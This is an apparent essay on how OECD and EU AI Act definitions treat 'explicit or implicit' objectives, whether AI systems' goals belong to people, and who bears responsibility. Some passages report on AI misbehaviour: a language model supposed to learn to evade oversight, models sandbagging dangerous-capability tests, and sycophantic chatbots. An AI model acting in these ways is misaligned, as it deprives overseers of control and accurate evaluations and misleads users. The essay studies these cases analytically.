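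Later writers have mostly not discussed the different senses of "implicit". Sun and colleagues, in their review of definitions, note that the memorandum allows an objective to be "implicit" but do not separate the word's senses. The Commission's guidelines define the word in yet another way, by what one can deduce about a system.

The OECD has since begun to use different words for machines that form goals. In February 2026 it published a paper on AI agents, programs that use tools and act with some independence. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that the paper reserves the word "agency" for a capacity that includes "independent goal formulation", and that a thermostat can act autonomously without it. The paper takes the 2023 definition as its framework, and all 18 of the sources it compares mention objectives. The OECD's post about the paper, *Can we create a clear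 understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes both single agents and groups of them as systems that "pursue goals". That language is stronger than any in the memorandum, but a system can pursue a goal that its user gave it. If the OECD had meant "implicit objectives" to refer to goals that machines formulate independently, it would hardly have needed a second term for them.

### Misalignment, for explicit objectives only

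The memorandum also defines misalignment, the usual AI safety term for a conflict between a system's objective and what people want, but only for explicit objectives. It calls a system misaligned when the objective people have written into it does not match what they really intend. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish. Russell's example is the recommender that maximises clicks. The company specified clicks and the system delivered them, but on Russell's account it manipulated users and polarised societies in the process.

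The restriction makes sense given the four categories, because finding a mismatch requires comparing the system's objective with the human one. This is possible when the system's objective is explicit, since it is stated in the code. When the objective is implicit in rules, there is nothing to compare, because the implicit objective is what the designer intends. If the red-light rule serves that intention badly, the fault is in the rule. When the objective is not fully known in advance, the system's estimate normally differs somewhat from the user's wishes at the start, and the system is meant to reduce that difference.

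Objectives that come from training data can also be mismatched, but engineers cannot check for this if they do not know what the objectives are. Russell, an adviser to the OECD, regarded this as worse than the Midas problem, because with language models "we don't even know what their objectives are". The memorandum's definition leaves this situation out. It also leaves out goal misgeneralization, since the warehouse robot could keep delivering parcels to the forklift even if its reward matched the firm's wishes perfectly.

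## The view that every objective belongs to a person

The warehouse robot's habit of heading for yellow fits none of the OECD's four categories, but people's decisions produced it. The firm bought yellow bins, wrote the reward and started the training. On one reading of the clause, every objective of an AI system belongs to a person or organisation, and an "implicit" objective is one that its owner has not stated. The firm's decisions would then be enough to make heading for yellow its objective. The OECD's memorandum and the AI Act both support this reading, although much of the supporting text is about who is responsible for AI systems rather than who chose their objectives.

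### Support in the texts

The main evidence is a sentence in the memorandum's passage on autonomy, which the OECD repeats in *What is AI?*. It says that the setting and development of a system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who started the development process, "even when the objectives are implicit". So although the OECD deleted "human-defined" from the definition, its explanation still traces every objective to a human. The OECD also says that responsibility for AI systems and their harmful effects "ultimately rests with humans".

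The AI Act treats AI systems as products. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines a system's recall, withdrawal from the market and CE marking, which shows that it conforms to EU rules. Providers and deployers (those who use a system under their own authority) are always people, companies, public authorities or other bodies. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider sets. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology* page, AI should serve "as a tool for people", and a tool's purposes are normally those of its maker or user.

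Unlike Article 3(1), the European Commission's guidelines also apply the word "designed" to objectives. They describe AI systems as "designed to operate according to one or more objectives", which may be "explicitly or implicitly defined". If an objective is defined, even implicitly, presumably somebody defined it.

The reading also fits how courts and legislatures treat machines. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), AI systems are legal objects, without rights or duties, wherever the law has addressed the matter. Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns against encouraging such arguments and insists that the companies behind AI agents should be responsible for what the agents do. If every objective belongs to a person, one can reply to the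 airline that its chatbot had only the objectives of the companies that built and used it.

The philosopher John Searle argued more generally in support of this position that a computer's states have at most "derived intentionality", because whatever they seem to be about comes from the people who designed the computer. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reply that this matters little to lawyers, who already attribute intentions to corporations without asking whether those intentions are original or derived.

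### Ayres and Balkin on risky agents

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a related argument about intentions, starting from a possible gap in liability. Liability under free speech, copyright and criminal law often depends on what someone intended. AI programs, "at least the ones we currently have", do not have intentions in the way people do. A company that replaced its staff with programs might therefore escape liability for conduct that would have been unlawful if its staff had done it.

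Ayres and Balkin then argue that the law should judge the people involved rather than the program. In their view, people use AI to replace human thought and action, which affects other people, and the people on both sides are "always the real parties in interest". Agency law already makes a principal, such as an employer, answer for an agent. Ayres and Balkin apply this to AI, arguing that people can be liable for what a program does on their behalf, for carelessness in designing, training or supervising it, and for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks for users or others.

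Courts would still need to judge conduct that has no intention behind it, and Ayres and Balkin point out that the law has two ways to do this. Courts can ascribe an intention, for example by treating someone who knew that an injury was practically certain as if they had wanted it. Or they can apply an objective standard, usually reasonable care, whatever the person actually intended. Ayres and Balkin propose using both. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who design, maintain and use it to reasonable care, or to a stricter standard where a human doing the same work would face one. For example, a firm that replaced its human financial advisers with a program would owe its clients the same duties as before.

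The law sometimes has good reason to require proof of a state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin argue that this rule protects human liberty, since people who feared being sued for honest mistakes would contribute less to public debate. That reason does not apply to a program, which has no such liberty and does not fear lawsuits.

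Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents a list of crimes when a user asks what crimes a certain person has committed. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice, and they compare it to a defectively designed product, not a careless journalist. Its designers would be liable if they were negligent, for instance in choosing the training data, testing the model or filtering its outputs. Users do have intentions, so a user who designed a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, regardless of whether it was true, and published the result would have acted with actual malice.

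This argument supports holding people responsible, but does not show that every objective is theirs. Presumably nobody at the company wanted the model to accuse an innocent person. If a program's harmful behaviour always reflected someone's intention, courts could simply examine that intention. Ayres and Balkin need objective standards because the harm may occur without anyone intending it.

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin's essay as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems lack mental states and so cannot have intentions, which means responsibility must always trace back to a human. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state, and that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. The two pairs disagree less than the label suggests, since both want courts to ascribe intentions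 to programs and the law to attribute a program's conduct to the people behind it.

### Sub-objectives and objectives for other systems

The OECD immediately qualifies its point about traceability by stating that some AI systems can "develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems".

Sub-objectives are the easier case for the view that every objective belongs to a person. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to book a trip to Lisbon, and the assistant notices that the manager's passport has expired and applies for a new one. The manager never mentioned the passport, but renewing it serves the manager's purpose.

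In an experiment by Gervais and Nay, an AI agent behaved similarly. They told it to build a working web server with a login system, then obstructed it with missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never replaced the objective, even when it gave up. It did change its methods, sometimes switching to another programming language or writing its own replacements for software it could not install. One task cannot show that agents always behave this way, but it does show that a system can form sub-objectives without departing from the objective people gave it.

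A sub-objective is harder to attribute to a person when it conflicts with something else the person wants. If the assistant cancels the manager's hospital appointment to free up the dates, the cancellation also serves the trip, but it would be odd to call it the manager's objective.

Objectives that one system sets for another are hard to assign to a person for a different reason. Suppose a company asks a planning program to cut its energy bill, and the program instructs a second program to keep the warehouse at 12 degrees. The second program's objective is explicit because it is in writing, but no person wrote it and perhaps no person has read it. Reading "implicit" as "unstated" does not help show whose objective it is. One can still attribute the objective to the company because the company started the first program, but that repeats the traceability argument.

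### Causing an objective and choosing its content

That argument assumes that whoever causes a system to have an objective also chooses what the objective is. If a firm hires a decorator and leaves the colour to her, and she paints the office green, the firm's decision to hire her is a cause of the green walls, but the firm did not choose green. A person can start a chain of causes of any length without choosing what happens along the way.

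The examples so far compare as follows.

| Objective | Did people cause the system to have it? | Did people choose its content? |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot: put items in the bin | yes | yes |
| Warehouse robot: head for yellow | yes | no |
| Coding agent: switch to another programming language | yes | no, but they chose the task it served |
| Second program: keep the warehouse at 12 degrees | yes | no, the first program did |

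The answer in the middle column is always "yes", because somebody built or started every one of these systems. Traceability therefore supports only the claim about causes. The yellow habit and the bin can both be traced to a person, but that doesn't show that somebody chose both.

The same examples give reason to doubt that "implicit" means "unstated". An owner who has merely left an objective unstated could state it when asked. The firm could easily say that it wants its robot not to crush the parcels, but nobody there could say that the robot heads for yellow until the first grey bin or yellow forklift arrives. The guidelines seem to allow for objectives like this one. Right after describing systems as "designed" to follow objectives, the European Commission adds that implicit objectives "may arise from the training data" or from the system's interaction with its environment. Designers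 can create the conditions for an objective to arise without having that objective in mind.

If the firm discovers the yellow habit in a test and sells the robots anyway, it has at least accepted the habit, which is closer to choosing it. A court could then ascribe an intention to the firm in the way Ayres and Balkin describe. But people can accept only the objectives they know about, and the OECD concedes that engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in their training data.

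Tracing an objective to a person also has a practical limit. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on the history of non-human legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers. For two thousand years these have acted through human officeholders whom the law could locate, question and replace. Rajagopalan argues that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position. The OECD's "always" is plausible as a claim that some human started the process, but less plausible as a claim that a court could find that person.

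### Whether causation is enough

A defender of the reading can accept all this and reply that responsibility requires only causation. In October 2026, politicians in the European Parliament argued over whether to revive a proposed law on AI liability that the Commission had withdrawn in 2025. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The manufacturer pays for the damage, though it never chose to make an exploding charger. Centre-right members answered that the AI Act was enough.

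The EU's new Product Liability Directive already takes this approach to software. Under the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, companies that design products able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the warehouse robot leaves a heavy parcel on a yellow forklift and the parcel falls on a visitor's foot, the visitor must prove the injury, a defect in the robot and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, the visitor need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court does not have to decide whose objective it was to head for yellow. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European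 Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary, so courts have yet to apply it to a robot like this.

The reply works well for compensation, but it also removes a reason for insisting that every objective belongs to a person. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the directive lets the victim claim from the importer, who may have had no part in training the system. The purpose is to give the victim an enforceable claim, regardless of who set the objectives. The OECD likewise notes that its definition "intentionally does not address" liability and leaves each jurisdiction free to regulate it. A court could therefore make a company pay for the injury even if it accepted that nobody chose the robot's yellow habit.

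Blame, however, often depends on what people knew or wanted. In US copyright law, for example, damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Ayres and Balkin accept that a language model cannot infringe wilfully, and ask instead whether the people who designed and used it acted reasonably.

Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have looked for a stricter link between people and machines than causation. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for people to remain in control of such systems and morally responsible for what the systems do. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, summarises them. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons ("tracking"), and its actions must be traceable to a "proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one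 person who designs or uses it. The OECD's kind of tracing requires only that a human started the development, even without understanding what would come of it. The warehouse robot meets the OECD's condition but fails the tracking condition when it carries a parcel to the forklift, because it responds to the colour and not to anyone's reasons for wanting the parcel in the bin.

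## The view that the system has objectives of its own

On this reading of the clause, an AI system can have objectives of its own, which people discover by studying the system. The robot's habit of heading for yellow may be one of the robot's objectives even if nobody chose it. The main official support for this reading is in paragraphs 24 and 25 of the Commission's guidelines.

### Paragraphs 24 and 25

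In paragraph 24, the European Commission defines explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly into the system, such as maximising a cumulative reward. The OECD defines them similarly. Implicit objectives are goals that are not stated but may be deduced from "the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". They may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

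Unlike the OECD's categories, the Commission's definition of implicit objectives in paragraph 24 provides a way of finding them, which is to observe the system rather than ask its designer. An engineer who sees the robot ignore a grey bin and deliver a parcel to a yellow forklift can deduce that its goal is to bring items to yellow things, although how reliable such deductions are is a separate question. The goal arose from the robot's interaction with a warehouse where every bin was yellow. It easily fits the Commission's definition but none of the OECD's categories.

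The words "underlying assumptions" fit this reading less well, because the assumptions underlying a system may be those of its designers. The rule about red lights rests on the assumption that stopping prevents collisions, from which one can deduce the designers' aim of protecting lives.

According to paragraph 10, the elements of the definition need not all be present both while people build a system and while they use it. A reward that engineers switch off after training can therefore still count as the robot's explicit objective.

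In paragraph 25, the Commission explains Recital 12's statement that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. It describes objectives as "internal to the system" and the intended purpose as "externally oriented". For example, the objectives of a company's virtual assistant may be to answer questions about a set of documents with high accuracy and few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help a department with certain tasks, which could require documents in a particular format and questions limited to the department's field. Whether the assistant fulfils that purpose also depends on things around it, such as the customer service workflow, the data and the instructions for use.

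An assistant can meet its objectives but fail to serve its purpose, or the reverse. Suppose a refunds department has loaded last year's refund policy. The assistant answers every question accurately from its documents, but the department pays out the wrong amounts. Or suppose the assistant gets one answer in ten wrong, but the staff check its answers and still finish sooner than before. If the company then moves the assistant to the legal department and gives it new documents, its purpose changes but its objectives stay the same.

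The example does not show that the objectives are the assistant's own in any strong sense. Developers set and measure targets for accuracy and failure rates, and the Commission does not suggest that the assistant chose them itself. "Internal" may mean only that the objectives concern how the assistant gets from a question to an answer. An implicit objective would have been a better example. If the assistant had learned from users' ratings to sound certain regardless of what the documents contain, it would have a goal that no developer set, and paragraph 24 would cover it.

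### Two signals in Recital 12

The guidelines are not binding, so this reading also needs support in the Act. Recital 12 provides some by stating that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose "in a specific context". A learned goal can differ in this way. In a warehouse with yellow bins, the robot's goal coincides with its intended purpose of moving picked goods, but in one with grey bins it does not.

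Someone who thinks that every objective belongs to a person can reply that people other than the provider have objectives too. A hospital that buys the robot to carry laundry, for example, has an objective that differs from the provider's intended purpose. The contrast between objectives and intended purpose therefore allows for the system having its own objectives but does not require it.

Another sentence in the European Commission's text of Recital 12 counts against this view. It describes machine learning approaches as ones that "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives", which suggests that the objectives are set before the learning begins. The recital similarly describes logic- and knowledge-based approaches as working from a representation of "the task to be solved", and somebody has to set that task.

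In the guidelines, the Commission repeats the phrase about learning and applies it to every main type of machine learning. It therefore places objectives before learning in one paragraph but allows in another that they may "arise from the training data". Paragraph 36 describes self-supervised learning as using data to create "its own labels or objectives". One of the examples is a language model learning to predict text, so the "objectives" there are training targets, not goals the machine invented.

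One can reconcile the recital's two sentences by giving "objectives" a different meaning in each. In the sentence about learning, it would mean the training target, and in the contrast with intended purpose, it would mean what the finished system tends to bring about. The robot, for example, learned from data how to get items into bins but came out of training with a different goal. But a court might prefer a single meaning, and the training target fits both sentences because it exists before learning starts and can differ from the provider's intended purpose. On balance, the recital supports this reading less than the guidelines do.

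### What lawyers make of agents

AI agents should be a good test of this view, because definitions of them often mention goals. Steptoe's *AI Agents*, a law firm's guide, describes systems that carry out sequences of actions "to achieve objectives" with limited human involvement, but these objectives need not be the agent's own. *Mind the Gap* (2026) draws on technical documents from six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, to define an agent as pursuing "defined goals" with little human intervention "once objectives are set". That wording suggests that people set the objectives and the agent then pursues them.

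Legal writers mostly conclude that agents are AI systems without relying on the clause. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find that an agent satisfies "every element" of Article 3(1). They explain how it does so for three elements:

- Autonomy covers the range from agents that need confirmation for each action to fully autonomous ones.
- Adaptiveness covers memory and adjustment to feedback.
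- Influence on environments covers the use of tools to change things outside the system.

They offer no such explanation for objectives. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, another law firm's commentary, also introduces the definition in terms of autonomy, adaptiveness and outputs.

The European Commission's page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* similarly describes agents as receiving input from their environment and acting on it, without mentioning goals. It concludes that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, but calls the Commission's views "only preliminary". According to MLex, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions.

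One practitioner, Ryan Donnelly, does apply the clause. In *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, an article for the compliance software company Enzai, he argues that agents often pursue objectives that are "implicit, underspecified or emergent". An agent told to find the best candidate for a job must break the goal down, select tools and make judgement calls. Donnelly thinks a definition limited to explicit objectives might have missed agents with emergent sub-goals. But the instruction to find a candidate already gives this agent an explicit objective. Its sub-goals, such as comparing CVs, also serve the recruiter's purpose, much as renewing the passport served the manager's trip to Lisbon.

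Nannini and colleagues give a more useful example in discussing human oversight. A language model's training text may contain many examples of people, organisations or AI systems evading oversight, and reinforcement learning may also have rewarded the model for evading it. Either could lead the model to evade oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid this. If it did so across many situations, evading oversight would be a learned goal that conflicts with an explicit instruction.

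In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues say that a system that modifies its own goals without outside intervention, control or oversight belongs to "the domain of science fiction". This is compatible with a system having a goal that nobody chose, because the system can have such a goal without ever having changed its goals. The warehouse robot, for example, acquired its yellow habit in training and has kept it.

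### Dennett's intentional stance

None of these lawyers explains what it would mean for a machine to have an objective, and their wording allows two answers. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) repeats the Commission's statement that one may deduce implicit objectives from behaviour. Reed Smith, also a law firm, describes them as "implicitly derived from the system's behaviour and interactions". A deduced objective might be something hidden inside the system, for which the behaviour is evidence, whereas an objective derived from behaviour may be only a pattern in what the system does. Reed Smith probably intended no difference, but it matters because a machine can have an objective in the second sense without having anything like a wish inside it.

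The best philosophical defence of attributing goals to machines takes roughly the second view. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its moves. The player could take what Dennett calls the physical stance, and trace the machine's physical state using the laws of nature. The player could also take the design stance, and follow the program on the assumption that it works as designed. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict using the design stance.

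The player's best hope is to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain information and certain goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and working out its most rational move. "Intentional" here is a philosopher's term for states that are about something, as a belief can be about a knight. It does not mean "deliberate".

Such predictions are often imprecise but still useful. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, observes that a typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit. If there are thirty legal moves and the computer always picks one of the best six, a player who guesses among those six will be right one time in six instead of one in thirty.

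The intentional stance works for the warehouse robot too. A person who reads the manual and takes the design stance will wrongly expect parcels in the grey bin. The physical stance would require tracing the robot's electronics in detail. Someone who supposes the robot is trying to bring items to yellow things can predict at once that it will pass the grey bin and stop at the forklift.

In 1971, Dennett considered it beside the point whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs and desires. Ascribing them lets us predict its behaviour, and the predictions are the same if we speak of stored information and "goal-specifications" instead. The method works regardless of what the machine is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious. The irrelevance of origin answers Searle, because attributing a goal can still predict what a computer does even if its states get their meaning from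 its designers.

By 1981, Dennett was making the stronger claim that a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Dennett also denied that this depends on the observer, since people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then predicts well is a matter of fact. He illustrated the point with imaginary Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street from physics alone. They foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, the robot may approach the forklift from either side, carrying a box or a bag, and the parcel still ends up next to something yellow.

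### Does a thermostat have goals?

If a system has goals whenever attributing goals to it predicts its behaviour well, a thermostat seems to have goals. We can predict that it will switch on the boiler by saying that it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is at 18. Many people would conclude from this that the test is too easy to pass.

Dennett does exclude some objects, because attributing a goal has to provide predictive power that one did not already have. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But everybody already knew that it would not move, and the belief and the desire were invented to fit.

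Dennett mostly accepts the objection about the thermostat but denies that it damages his view. He considers the thermostat an extremely poor example of a system with goals. Its few belief-like states are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices. Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. The improved thermostat also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer.

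Each addition to the device leaves fewer other jobs it could do without changes, and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about this room and its temperature. Dennett finds "no magic moment" when a mere thermostat turns into something with real beliefs. People differ from thermostats in degree, though the difference is enormous.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test, the "unity condition": a goal must unite cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but they have the goal of getting food in common. A simple thermostat fails this test because one mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

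If the warehouse robot only steers towards the yellowest part of its camera image, it resembles the thermostat. But if it also goes around obstacles, waits for doors and takes another aisle when the usual one is blocked, and still ends up at something yellow, the goal of reaching yellow things connects behaviour that no single simple mechanism explains.

An ordinary thermostat is not an AI system under the EU AI Act, whether or not it has objectives of its own. An AI system must also be able to infer how to generate outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems based only on rules that people have defined to execute operations automatically.

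### How much the reading has to claim

Calling objectives "internal" does not distinguish this reading, because a kitchen timer's setting is internal to the timer and is still the cook's objective. Defenders have to claim that some objectives are facts about what a system tends to bring about, whether or not anyone chose them. These objectives must also be more than a convenient way of talking, because the Commission describes them as arising from data and interaction. Objectives understood as real patterns, in Dennett's sense, meet that requirement. Defenders do not need the further claim that such a system is a believer in the fullest sense, since the clause does not mention beliefs.

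Dennett ascribes beliefs and desires together, which complicates even this modest attribution. The robot might "want" to bring items to yellow things, or it might "want" to put them in bins and "believe" that everything yellow, and nothing else, is a bin. Both descriptions predict the same deliveries. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. This hardly matters for Article 3(1), which does not require identifying a system's objective, but it would matter for any rule that did.

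Attributing an objective to a system also implies nothing about whether it is conscious, whether it has rights or who is to blame for what it does. Even if heading for yellow is the robot's goal and not the firm's, a court can still ask whether anyone should have tested the robot with a grey bin.

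## The view that the clause hides the people responsible

Some critics fear that if official texts describe AI systems without mentioning the people who build them, officials will stop asking who should have tested a system. The change from "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit" objectives did remove a reminder that people set a system's objectives. There is less evidence that it changes who has to answer for a system, because laws with the newer wording still place duties on the companies that develop and use AI.

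### Salvaggio's "system from nowhere"

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares four official definitions from 2019 to 2026 and checks whether each refers to the people who make AI systems. Salvaggio counts two such references in the OECD's 2019 definition, which says that people define the objectives and that the systems "are designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both in 2023, and the AI Act has only the second. The newest definition, from a panel of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, has neither and does not mention objectives.

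According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and modern ones all learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects to the last phrase because "experience" suggests that the machine acquired the data by itself. The data are things that people wrote, drew or photographed and that companies then collected, often over the objections of the people who made them.

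Salvaggio calls this way of writing the "system from nowhere", after the scholar Donna Haraway's criticism of knowledge that claims to come from no particular standpoint. The label also applies to passages outside the definition, such as the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Salvaggio replies that human feedback in training strengthened the habit, and that executives released the chatbots anyway because their business depends on keeping users engaged. A regulator who accepts this explanation instead of the panel's may ask to see the reward function and the training data rather than study the chatbots. Salvaggio expects the panel's wording to have the most effect in countries without their own AI researchers, which may have only the panel's report to consult.

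The panel mentions companies more often than this criticism suggests. It reports that the private sector produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, that many decisions about training data and safeguards "sit inside private firms", and that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Salvaggio quotes with approval a line in which the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but argues that the definition undermines that line. One could equally conclude that the panel left people out of its definition but still identified them a few pages later.

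The criticism is stronger against the panel's passages on deception. The panel writes there that models may do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities because people instruct them to or because the models "autonomously choose" to, but it does not mention the training that would produce such a choice. Salvaggio wants the next version to name the developers, data annotators, content moderators and decision-makers behind these systems. The panel could do so in its first comprehensive report, announced for 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

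### Words from psychology

Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, extend the criticism from definitions to the whole vocabulary of AI rules. They argue that words such as "learning", "values" and "trust" carry assumptions about human beings into rules about machines. People have fairly stable characters, so it is reasonable to expect a colleague who has behaved well for years to behave decently in a new situation. An AI agent with an equally good record has shown only that it works under the conditions it has met so far. If it has delivered perfectly to yellow bins for a year, for example, that is no evidence of how it will handle grey ones.

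An organisation that "trusts" an agent may therefore give it tasks that nobody has tested it on. When something goes wrong, talking about what the agent decided or intended draws attention away from the people who configured it. Lasser-Chere and colleagues call this "institutional responsibility laundering", and they think it can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist. Microsoft explained that long conversations could confuse the model. It limited their length and added settings for the chatbot's tone. They suggest that if Microsoft had described the outputs as drifting from their expected statistical profile, it might have thought of software that detects such drift. They concede that they cannot show this, and that a limit on length makes sense under either description. Their analysis is conceptual and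 includes no data on whether vocabulary changes what organisations do.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues turn their argument into six questions for checking a document and apply them to the AI Act. Besides the ban on manipulation in Article 5, they criticise three provisions:

- Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition systems as ones for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions". They reply that such systems only sort patterns in images and sound into categories that a culture has constructed.
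- Article 14 requires human overseers to "properly understand" the capacities and limitations of a high-risk system. They think that this treats oversight as a relationship between two minds.
- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle" and has rules for those that "continue to learn" after sale. They read this as language about a person's character.

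They do not examine Article 3(1). One of their questions is whether a document explains an agent's behaviour by its intent or values. A reader could add "objectives" to that list, though an objective can also be a training target, which is not psychological.

They also accept "learning" as a description of training, because data change a model's parameters, but they object to using the word for a finished system whose parameters are fixed. Article 15 seems to use the word in the sense they accept, since a system that continues to learn after sale presumably still has changing parameters. The robot's yellow habit also came from training, so by their standard one may say that the robot learned it, although they might still object to calling it the robot's goal.

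They worry that, under Article 14, an overseer who supposedly understood the system will take the legal blame for a failure that technical safeguards would have prevented. This criticism is hardly about hidden people, since the article puts a duty on human overseers. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a similar situation a "moral crumple zone", where a human operator takes the blame for a machine that nobody in that position could really control. Lasser-Chere and colleagues extend the term to the opposite case, in which the machine gets the blame, so no person is held responsible.

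Restoring "human-defined" might make people less likely to blame the machine, but it could also lead them to blame the wrong person. If a human must have defined the robot's habit of heading for yellow, the most obvious candidate is whoever was supervising the warehouse that day.

### Whether "human-defined" is accurate

*Lineage Entries*, a set of essays on AI definitions by Custis, Walker and colleagues from the US organisation Aspen Digital, includes both a defender and critics of the older phrase. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, calls the changes in the OECD's 2023 text "striking and problematic". Mitchell asks what an implicit objective is supposed to be, and guesses that it may be a task the system sets itself, such as fetching and cutting the bread when someone tells it to make a sandwich. Even then, Mitchell argues, a person has defined the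 goal, but the new wording leaves that person out. Mitchell thinks this makes AI look like something that exists apart from its makers, which feeds misunderstanding and hype. Mitchell also objects to the verb "infers", because in everyday language only someone who thinks can infer.

The sandwich example fits Mitchell's argument because every step serves the goal that the person set. But the yellow habit serves no one's goal, so the obvious reply to the critics is that "human-defined" would be inaccurate there. Christine Custis and Nathan Walker, who review older definitions in the same collection, both doubt that the phrase still fits AI agents. Custis points to the AI company Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method, in which AI models guide the development of other models according to principles that people wrote. Custis suggests that such principles are more abstract than objectives, so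 people may not have defined the objectives themselves. Walker calls the phrase "ideal when emphasizing human responsibility" but argues that developers increasingly design agents to define their own intentions.

Walker proposes the wording "direct or indirect human-defined objectives" for US federal law. This keeps people in the definition and easily covers the steps of making a sandwich. It covers the yellow habit only if the firm "indirectly defined" a habit it did not know about, which would make "define" mean "cause". If lawmakers want to mention people, it would be more accurate to say, for instance, that people or organisations develop the system than that they define its objectives. The AI Act already does this in part with the phrase "designed to operate".

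Salvaggio can criticise a company for releasing a sycophantic chatbot without showing that anyone there wanted one. It is enough that the company's training strengthened the habit and its executives released the chatbot anyway. Yet Salvaggio accuses the panel of mistaking "engineered behavior for emergent behavior", as if behaviour had to be one or the other. The yellow habit is both, because the engineers produced it through their choices without planning it.

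### Ten definitions compared

If the phrase "human-defined" kept people responsible, the texts that contain it would probably demand the most from developers. Official texts use at least four kinds of wording. Sun and colleagues collected most of the examples below in their review, and Custis and colleagues quote the US federal and Colorado laws.

| Wording | Text | Words on objectives | Status |
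|---|---|---|---|
| Human-defined | US National AI Initiative Act | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | federal law since January 2021 |
| Human-defined | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | the same words | voluntary international standard |
| Human-defined | China's GB/T 41867 (2022) | "for a given human-defined target" | national standard |
| Explicit or implicit | Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | drawn from the OECD's 2023 text | treaty, binding on states that ratify it |
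| Explicit or implicit | Colorado AI Act | "for any explicit or implicit objective" | enacted May 2024, start later postponed |
| Explicit or implicit | California Senate Bill 53, defining an AI "model" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | enacted September 2025 |
| Objectives, source not stated | AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST (2023) | "for a given set of objectives" | voluntary framework |
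| Objectives, source not stated | South Korea's framework act on AI | "for a given goal" | in force since 22 January 2026 |
| No objectives | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | none | non-binding |
| No objectives | UN panel's preliminary report (2026) | none | scientific report |

Definitions of AI did not move steadily away from human authorship. UNESCO left objectives out of its definition in 2021, while the OECD's still included "human-defined". NIST dropped the phrase ten months before the OECD did. Salvaggio's series also begins, in 2019, with an unusually clear reference to people. In 2018, the European Commission had described AI as systems that act "to achieve specific goals", without specifying whose goals.

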